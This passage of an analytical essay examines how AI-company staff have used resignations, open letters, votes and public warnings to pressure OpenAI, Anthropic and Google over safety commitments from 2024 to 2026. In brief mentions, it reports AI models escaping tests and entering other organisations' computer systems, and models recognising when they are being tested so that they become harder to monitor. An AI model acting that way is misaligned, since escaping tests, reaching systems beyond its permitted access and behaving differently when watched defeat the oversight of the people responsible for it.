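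The letter was also the closest that the employees who left OpenAI in 2024 came to acting together. But the signers did not threaten to resign, and most had already left. They had little leverage over OpenAI except the ability to speak publicly, which some had already refused to give up for money.

### What changed, and what caused it

The results fall into a clear pattern once one asks what each change cost OpenAI.

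| | What OpenAI did | Cost to OpenAI | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | Dropped them within six days of the Vox report | Very low | Press coverage and the anger of current staff |
| Share sales | Opened them equally to former staff in June | Low | Criticism of the earlier rules |
| Safety oversight | Set up a new board committee in late May | Low at first | Resignations and publicity together |
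| Computing power | Restated the 20% promise in looser terms | Low | Questions from senators |
| Safety teams | Did not restore Superalignment, and later broke up AGI Readiness | Would have been moderate | No change to explain |
| Pace of releases | No visible slowdown | Would have been high | No change to explain |

Resignations alone had not been enough to change OpenAI's exit terms. People had been leaving for years, and several safety researchers had left in the months before Vox published its report. The law had not changed that week either. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, had severely restricted such terms in severance agreements in 2023, though its decision did not cover supervisors (IT Brew, 2024). OpenAI kept its terms for more than a year after that decision. A formal complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's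 agreements came only in July, after the reversal.

Between 17 and 23 May, the terms became public and everyone at OpenAI could read about them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and two other executives answered staff questions about the agreements at the weekly meeting on 22 May. Current staff had reason to be angry even if they did not care about AI safety. Each of them would leave one day, and much of their pay was in units that the company claimed the power to cancel. As in November 2023, employees with very different views about AI had the same financial interest.

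Legal risk may still have made the decision easier. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and OpenAI's lawyers could presumably see that the terms might fail in court. Altman's claim that a revision was already under way also deserves some weight. If the revision began about a month before 18 May, that was around when Kokotajlo refused to sign, so his refusal may have prompted it. Either way, he probably contributed more by refusing to sign and saying so than by no longer working for OpenAI.

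OpenAI announced its **safety committee** on 28 May, eleven days after Leike explained his resignation. It had just lost both leaders of its best-known safety team and needed to reassure staff, customers and governments. The resignations probably mattered more for the committee than for the exit terms, although nobody can separate their effect from that of the bad press. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman sat on it himself. In August OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI security, to its board. In September Kolter became the committee's chair, Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay a release. On paper, that is a stronger check than OpenAI had in the spring.

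**The pace of releases.** OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before it announced Sutskever's departure. It released a smaller version in July, the first of its o1 reasoning models in September, and the full o1 and the video generator Sora in December. There is no evidence that OpenAI slowed down, though it might have moved even faster if the safety researchers had stayed quiet. OpenAI never had to refuse a particular delay, because none of the people who left had asked for one.

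**Team structure.** OpenAI reorganised its safety staff repeatedly, but not as the leavers had wanted. It moved much of the Superalignment team's work into other research groups, where some people continued similar projects. The company argued, reasonably, that testing models under development was more useful than theoretical work on future ones. A team's closure doesn't prove that its research stopped, but the researchers lost a group with its own leaders and claim on computing power. In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a researcher at the company since 2017. OpenAI disbanded that team too, early in 2026, and 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026) reported in July that Achiam had left.

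The earlier inequality, q × D > C, fits these results fairly well. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the exit terms, since it said it had never used them, while keeping them might have damaged recruitment and turned its own staff against it. Slowing its releases would have lost it customers and investors while it was racing competitors. The damage that fourteen scattered departures could do was far too small to outweigh that loss, and leaders had no reason to think one more concession would stop the next researcher from leaving.

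### What the leavers did next

Several of those who left have had more influence from outside OpenAI than they appear to have had inside it. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read it. Brundage founded an institute in 2026 to promote outside audits of the leading AI companies. After leaving, both could publish work that OpenAI might not have approved. Kokotajlo had complained to Goldman of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish.

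The former employees have had mixed success in politics. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. They argued that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed it the following month. In 2025 California passed a narrower law that protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Those provisions resemble two of the requests in the right-to-warn letter, although many other people had also campaigned for them.

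In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, among them Kokotajlo, Saunders and Campbell, also filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the company. The next month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Unlike the former employees, the attorneys general could block the restructuring, so the brief probably mattered mainly as support for officials who were already worried. Campbell's testimony in May 2026 had less effect on the result. A jury rejected the lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

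Outside critics have also kept former employees' complaints in circulation. A year after Leike resigned, two watchdog groups published a collection of them, which Fortune covered in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). Yet safety staff continued to leave one at a time. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. This was days before OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers.

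Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI and resumed his research on controlling more capable systems. Schulman followed in August but stayed only about six months. Todor Markov, one of the researchers Goldman names, also moved there. OpenAI lost some of its best safety researchers to a direct competitor, which made their departures more damaging. Leaving was also much easier for them because they could continue the same work, for good pay, at a company they trusted more.

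Anthropic's safety researchers have no such obvious place to go. Most other companies with frontier models for them to study have made weaker safety promises than Anthropic, and some of its researchers have already left one of those companies in protest. Government institutes and nonprofits would welcome them but have less computing power and less access to unreleased models. An Anthropic researcher who wants to resign over safety may therefore have to give up their research too.

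## Anthropic's own test: the 2026 policy change and resignations

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. This gave its safety staff the kind of grievance that had driven researchers out of OpenAI two years earlier, but none of them appears to have resigned publicly over it. In September a researcher resigned publicly, and his warning spread much further than any earlier one. However, he had joined after Anthropic dropped the promise, and he did not accuse the company of breaking a promise.

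### What staff knew before February

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. On the day of the announcement, he published a long personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he had first pushed for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic made it.

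Some staff therefore had plenty of warning. Karnofsky collected private feedback on drafts and describes a debate, mostly inside the company, about whether the new public goals would be as powerful as the old commitments. He does not say how many employees saw the drafts or whether anyone objected to dropping the pause.

Staff who saw a draft were best placed to threaten to resign, because leaders had not yet decided. If someone did and won a concession, outsiders would not know. Karnofsky calls the revision a "very long and effortful process". Resistance from colleagues may have slowed it, or rewriting a policy that affects so many departments may simply take a year.

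### The argument over the change

Karnofsky's case starts from the old policy, which people generally understood to require Anthropic, above certain levels of capability, to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from thieves backed by a government. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. The research institute RAND had concluded that the highest grade of such security was not yet possible, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Anthropic would have had to stop, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

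He thinks that would have been a mistake. He argues that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, and has written a private document on when one might be right. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave a further reason, which was that its staff had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force the company to stop.

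If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic stood to lose much more by keeping the promise (C in the earlier inequality) in 2026 than in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds. By 2026, keeping it could have meant a halt lasting years, or restrictions with much the same effect. In the worked example, even the certain loss of forty researchers was not enough to make Anthropic keep to a one-year pause. Employees who made the same calculation may have decided that threatening to resign was pointless.

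Critics on LessWrong accepted some of this but objected to how Anthropic had previously described the policy. One commenter recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true to some extent, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. Mowshowitz also accused the company of going back on its commitments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*.

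Other commenters said that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, as did Karnofsky through his wife, Daniela Amodei. Commenters also said that new state laws require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that deletes a commitment may also prevent regulators from enforcing it.

At least one senior safety researcher defended the change in the same discussion. Karnofsky calls him only "Evan", presumably Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. After critics quoted his earlier praise for the policy's clear conditions for pausing, he answered that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, and that this had become extremely unlikely. Hubinger was also the first prominent employee to support the researcher who resigned in September.

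### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation by letter on 9 February, 15 days before the new policy came out. In the letter, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI and from a "whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, both in himself and in an organisation "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

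Sharma did not name any policy, product or decision in his letter. He led a safeguards team and might well have seen a draft of the revision, but the idea that he resigned in protest against it is a guess. People online also guessed that he objected to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 a few days earlier. His remark about pressure shows that he left partly over safety, but his departure is not evidence that anyone resigned over the pause.

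Even if he left because of the policy, he did not use his departure to influence it. He set no condition for staying, at least in public, and made no demand that colleagues could support.

Two other researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, had announced the week before that they were leaving to "start something new". In February, then, three well-known researchers left in about a week, just before a major retreat on safety, but two of them gave an ordinary reason and the third gave a very general one.

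### Why there was no visible exodus

Outsiders would almost certainly have missed a few quiet resignations over the policy. A company of 3,000 that loses 11% of its staff a year, roughly the rate implied by Anthropic's older retention figures, would lose about 27 people in an ordinary month, so five more would not stand out. But a walkout by a whole safety team would have been hard to hide, and nobody has reported one.

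**Many staff probably agreed with the change.** Anthropic recruits people who think it is better for a careful company to be at the frontier than to leave it to others, and the revision applied the same reasoning to the pause. The employee who kept a written list of reasons to quit decided none of them applied to the revision. In July, Anthropic staff were among the more than 1,100 people at AI companies who asked the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. That request fits the view that companies should slow down together rather than one at a time.

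**The change was more gradual inside the company than outside it.** In May 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, had already accused the company of weakening its policy without saying so. Employees who followed the subject had seen several such edits and perhaps a year of drafts. Some could have accepted the change and others could have left, at different times and long before the announcement. The gradual pace explains less about colleagues who had not seen a draft, because for them the central promise disappeared in a single day.

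**Leaving was expensive, but less so for longer-serving employees.** Those who had joined under the 2023 policy had the most reason to feel misled. By February 2026, many of them owned most of their original shares outright, and Anthropic was arranging a sale in which they could turn some into cash. Anyone who wanted that money before leaving had a reason to wait a few weeks. If the financial cost of leaving had been the main obstacle, some of them would probably have resigned in the spring, after the sale, but there is no sign of a wave of resignations then either.

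**Some dissent did stay private.** *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The events of September also showed that senior researchers held bleaker views than most of the public had realised.

Agreement is the best supported of these explanations, at least for the safety teams. Some of their senior members spoke up in September, under their own names and in very strong terms. They could easily have asked for the old promise back, but none did in their reported statements. They seem to have feared the technology without thinking that a pause by Anthropic alone would make it safer.

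Anthropic's leaders removed the policy's central promise and apparently lost nobody who was willing to give that as the reason. The next time they consider a similar change, they are likely to lower their estimate of q, the chance that staff will leave.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had spent three years on such research, mostly at OpenAI. He said that he was leaving the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

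Coxon accused both companies he had worked for of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The worry about self-improvement is that AI systems will design their own successors faster than anyone can check them. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He thought private companies should not be making this decision on their own.

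He gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that he had worked there for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. He told Axios he no longer stood to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The value of his grant is not public. If it had been $4 million over four years, for example, staying two more months would have earned him an eighth of it, or $500,000.

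That sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for a company about to go public. He still had a financial interest in the industry, because he kept his equity in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. But public fear or a legal ban would presumably hurt those shares too, so he was still speaking against his own interest.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing on. He also said that models were becoming harder to monitor because they often recognise when someone is testing them.

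So Coxon was not reporting a breach. He had joined in about May, more than two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He resigned over safety, but Anthropic could not have prevented his resignation by following its Responsible Scaling Policy in full. He also did not name a decision that would have kept him at the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, he urged other researchers to rethink their work and consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", leaving them to decide what those conditions should be.

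### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger answered within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that people at Anthropic really believe AI could kill everyone, and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a plan was not clearly on track. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he also said the risk from current models was low.

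Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had methods that could nudge a model towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align it. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

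These replies made the resignation much more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. An employee of four months could have misunderstood what he saw, but the head of alignment science was in a far better position to know and had no departure to justify. Hirschman expected exit to weaken voice by removing the people most likely to complain. In this case, one person's exit gave at least three people more senior in safety research a reason to speak.

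The effect of their replies on the staff's leverage is less clear. If Marks is right about senior employees, the people whose departure would hurt Anthropic most are also the most worried, which should make their threat to resign a powerful one. But executives may reason that anyone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction and still comes to work will not resign over a delayed report or a shorter test. Hubinger and Marks had also shown that they could say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. That makes speaking out less risky, and staff who can speak freely have one less reason to leave.

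### Why the warning spread so far

The first post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published its interview, and 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). X counts a view every time a post appears on a screen, so fewer than 169 million people saw it. The post still drew far more views than Jan Leike's very similar post about OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million, or Sharma's letter, which had about 1 million in its first two days.

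More senior people had already said much the same as Coxon, so neither his argument nor his rank explains the difference. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg attributes it mainly to timing. Public opinion had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in one poll disliked how fast companies were building them. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that models had broken out of tests and got into other organisations' computer systems, so Coxon's audience had heard of AI systems misbehaving a few weeks before his warning.

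Lichtenberg also points to research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief partly because they keep encountering it. This is much like Granovetter's thresholds, except that people adopt an opinion instead of joining a riot. Chance can determine which post starts a cascade. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or more credible than Leike.

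### What followed, and what was already under way

Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones wrote to Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban that same week.

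It would be easy to credit Coxon with all of this, but much of it had started before he resigned.

| After 8 September | What came before it | What the resignation probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton speak out | Staff letter on pacing, July | A great deal, since they were replying to Coxon |
| Amodei says he mostly agrees with Coxon | Anthropic's proposal that the industry slow down together, June | An occasion to repeat a position he already held |
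| Sanders and Casar introduce their ban | Sanders was already working on legislation | Attention, but probably not the bill itself |
| Cruz and Jones call for action | Escapes by AI models in July, anger about data centres | Probably the timing and some of the urgency |
| AI companies discuss auditing one another, late September | The same escapes and a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist | Unclear |
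| Anthropic delays a training stage, 30 November | Anthropic meets its research-automation threshold, 10 November | Unclear, and probably little |

The dates of the June proposal and the auditing talks come from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which also reports that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October.

Among other AI leaders, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to making a supporting statement, but he spoke a day too early to be responding. On 7 September he warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than its best public one. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had recently welcomed that public model with the words "AGI has arrived".

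Mowshowitz's *AI 185 Preference Cascade* argues that people were already starting to admit that they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon turned this cascade into an avalanche. Two comparisons support this account. Leike's warning had little political effect in 2024, so a resignation and a frightening message are not enough by themselves. In July, when public opinion was already much the same and the escapes had already happened, a letter from more than 1,100 staff did not cause the same uproar, so Coxon's posts seem to have added something.

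They did not persuade everyone in power. The Trump administration had just gotten the Group of 20 to endorse lighter regulation of AI, and the president was stressing the need to beat China. Congress had not passed the ban by early December.

### Whether Anthropic changed course

A spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also said it wanted a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models together. This position was consistent with the February revision, which had made slowing down depend largely on competitors.

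Amodei went further and said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, he also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, so he and Coxon had never really disagreed about the facts. This is a problem for anyone hoping to restrain Anthropic by exposing what its staff believe. An employee who confirms a danger can embarrass a company that denies it, but Anthropic had warned about human extinction for years, and Amodei could accept most of the criticism without changing the decision that Coxon objected to.

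Anthropic has not restored the promise to pause. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, two months before Coxon left. In November, Amodei still called a general halt infeasible and undesirable. The closest things to new commitments are the training delay and the 14-day wait before a new model helps with research, both of which he announced on 30 November.

The 14-day wait at least deals with the danger Coxon had described, a rush towards AI that improves itself. But Amodei announced it almost twelve weeks after the resignation, and soon after Anthropic had met its research-automation threshold. Pressure from staff and the public alarm that Coxon helped to raise may each have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

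Anthropic's capacity to build models barely changed. It lost one researcher, who had worked there for four months. At the hiring rate calculated earlier, it could have restored its headcount the same day. Two months later it released Claude Mythos 5.2.

Coxon's case shows that one person can change a public debate without weakening the company they leave. The difference matters to staff who want leverage, because losing their work hurts only Anthropic, while public alarm affects the whole industry and may even suit a company that wants governments to slow everyone down. Staff also can't rely on getting public attention, since Sharma held a more senior post than Coxon but drew less than 1% as much.

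The alarm could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money. Nolan reported in September that the company hoped to list as early as mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed in mid-November at $1.35 trillion. If Coxon's warning accounted for 1% of that $650 billion gap, it cost shareholders $6.5 billion, more than twice the damage assumed for forty departing researchers in the worked example. But nobody has shown that it accounted for any of the gap. Early targets are often optimistic, and investors had been selling AI shares shortly before the listing.

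### Departures since the listing

Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reports that around a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November, the day the company listed. Coxon spoke to the protesters, who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Anthropic's relations with outside safety researchers had also worsened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

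The departure that attracted attention after the listing was not about safety, as far as anyone has reported. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had announced in October that he was leaving. On 25 November, Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) repeated a claim that he was going to OpenAI, which came from an X account that tracks staff moves. He had resigned before the shares began trading, although the headline describes Anthropic as losing blood just after its listing.

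No protest resignation close to the scale of Coxon's has followed in the first two weeks of trading. People may have left quietly, and the lock-up still covers most of the staff's shares. Anyone who leaves over safety in 2027 will probably have more money than Coxon had in September, and will have to persuade a public that has already heard his warning.

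## Votes, open letters and pledges: pressure without leaving

Jacob Coxon gave up his job and shares before criticising Anthropic, while the senior colleagues who publicly agreed with him kept theirs. Staff who want to restrain the company from inside can also vote a special class of its stock, sign open letters or promise to resign together if it crosses a stated line. The vote has legal force, but letters and pledges usually work only if leaders fear that some signers will leave.

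### What employees can do with Class E stock

Anthropic created Class E stock as part of its listing. According to the cover of its prospectus, the shares are for employees other than the seven co-founders, carry no economic rights and give holders a vote "only on certain limited matters". They are separate from the options and stock units that have made staff rich.

Outsiders have described those limited matters differently. In September, a month before the filing, Reuters relayed a report that the employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues (Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). Popular AI (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the class votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit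 Trust.

Employees can't be breaking ties in ordinary stockholder votes, because the founders' Class F share carries a majority of those votes by itself. The Reuters description makes more sense if it refers to a dispute between the founders and the trust. If the founders wanted to change the trust's powers and the trustees objected, the employees' vote would decide the matter. On that reading, Reuters and Mowshowitz are describing the same arrangement.

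The trust's history also supports Mowshowitz. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, a power Fortune (2026) called a kill switch. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an older charter, found that a large enough stockholder vote could change the trust's powers. If an ordinary majority could now rewrite those powers, the founders could do it alone, so any real protection has to require someone else's consent, and the employees are a natural choice. The trust's own share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg notes, so the main legal threat to it is a change to the charter.

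If this is right, staff can veto one kind of attack on the trust by refusing to help the founders weaken it, but they can't use Class E to demand a pause, dismiss Dario Amodei or choose directors. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four, one of them subject to an additional approval. The trustees also appoint their own successors.

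**Class E gives staff no direct say over the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).** Stockholders of any class have no part in the procedure for changing it. Even the trust has only indirect influence; Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Employees could protect the trust, which could choose careful directors, who could reject a weaker policy, but the staff's vote would make no difference unless the founders and the trust both acted first. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without changing the trust's powers, so a Class E vote would not have stopped it.

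Because the stock is for employees, someone who resigns would probably lose the vote. They would keep any ordinary shares they owned, but the founders can outvote all of those. If safety-minded staff left in protest, the founders could more easily win over the remaining voters.

The effect of resignations on a staff vote depends on how Anthropic counts the votes. Suppose each of its 5,300 employees had one vote, and 55% opposed a plan to weaken the trust. The plan would lose by 2,915 votes to 2,385. If 531 opponents resigned and nobody replaced them, it would pass. If people who supported the founders replaced them, 266 resignations would be enough. Leaders choose whom to hire, and perhaps half the staff arrived in the nine months or so before November, so the electorate could change quickly even if nobody resigned in protest. If senior employees had more votes than recent recruits, a few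 hundred veterans could decide the result, and their resignations would matter more.

Class E is the only tool here that staff weaken by leaving. But being able to leave helps them use it, because an employee who could afford to resign would find it easier to vote against her own chief executive.

### Project Maven

In 2018, Google staff had no special stock, but they got the company to give up a military contract. The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google had joined the programme in 2017, and many employees learned of the company's involvement only from press reports.

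Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the project at once and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,000 signatures in early April. By mid-May there were nearly 4,000, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people were resigning. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than 5% had signed and about one in 7,000 was leaving.

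On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but reserved the right to do other military work. Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately and ban all work on warfare technology, so it met both demands only in part.

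Google's leaders could give in cheaply. Press reports put the contract's initial value at $9 million to $15 million. Internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year, but even that was about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. The cost of keeping a promise (C) was tiny, so the earlier inequality, q × D > C, could hold even if the chance of resignations (q) was low. A dozen resignations did little damage by themselves, but Google was competing hard for AI researchers, and its leaders couldn't tell how many of the other signers might follow or how many recruits would stay away.

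This makes Maven better evidence that staff can hold a company to small commitments than that they can hold it to a long pause. It also shows that a petition can work with far fewer than the 97% of staff who signed at OpenAI in 2023. At Anthropic, 5% of staff would be about 265 people, which might be enough to get a Risk Report published on time.

Google kept to the principles for a while. In October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them. It also lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

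In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Some employees objected, but there was no protest on the scale of 2018, and Google did not restore the promise.

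By then leaders had less reason to fear a staff protest. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter, but other employees could see that the company's tolerance had limits. Many of the 2018 signers had presumably moved on. The signers had won a written policy, but it lasted only as long as leaders wanted it or expected trouble for dropping it. Anthropic's staff would face the same problem if they won a change to the RSP, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

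### Letters in support of Anthropic's limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until the end of the week to agree. When Amodei refused, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

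Unlike Google's Maven protesters, who had opposed their own company's contract, employees of Google and OpenAI this time backed a competitor's limits and asked their own leaders to adopt them. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another, and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. By early March the letter had close to 900 signatures, roughly 800 of them from Google. The organisers verified where signers worked but let them stay anonymous.

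The signers did not threaten to resign, and they did not stop OpenAI from making a deal with the Pentagon, which it announced within hours of the deadline. Sam Altman said the deal preserved similar limits. A few days later he admitted that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added clearer wording about surveillance of Americans. Staff had criticised the deal, but so had the public, and some customers were switching to Claude. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned that month because she thought the company had not deliberated enough, but her resignation did not undo the deal.

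More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also supported Anthropic in court. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a 27 August ruling by a federal court in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Unlike the judge, the employees could not overturn the government's decision, but statements from competitors' staff may have made it harder to portray Anthropic's limits as eccentric.

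Anthropic's staff hardly needed to pressure their leaders, because most employees seem to have agreed with them. But the staff may still have strengthened Amodei's position. A negotiator whose best researchers would quit if he gave in has an extra reason to refuse, and once he tells the other side this, they have less reason to expect him to yield. There is no public evidence that Amodei used this argument.

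The episode suggests that staff can help leaders keep a promise that an outsider wants them to break, but it is poor evidence of what happens when the leaders themselves want to break it. Anthropic refused to give in to the government in the same week that it withdrew its commitment to pause, and employees who admired the refusal may have been less inclined to oppose the withdrawal.

### When speaking up costs someone their job

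On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out ("OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", Associated Press, October 2026).

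The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing work the company had asked for, and a company can also enforce a legitimate rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, what permission they had, and whether OpenAI had excused colleagues who did something similar. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 was hard to judge for the same reasons.

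Safety staff face unusual risks in this kind of dispute. A Google engineer could object to Project Maven without revealing how it worked, but a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe often needs confidential test results to prove it. The staff best able to support a complaint are therefore also the easiest to accuse of mishandling information. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it doesn't clearly cover a protest about how a company tests its models, and it generally excludes supervisors.

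A dismissed employee usually loses the same unvested shares as one who resigns, but doesn't choose when. The hypothetical Anthropic researcher had $4 million in unvested shares after the listing. If she thought there was a 2% chance that public criticism would get her fired, speaking up would cost her an expected $80,000. If the news from OpenAI raised her estimate to 10%, the expected cost would be $400,000. That is far less than the $4 million she would lose by resigning, but it might be enough to keep her quiet about a problem she wasn't sure of.

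Anthropic may be safer for critics. It promises to protect staff who report breaches of the RSP, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs after their alarming posts in September. But Amodei largely shared the opinions they gave. A researcher who gave an evaluator evidence the company wanted withheld would be a harder test of its tolerance.

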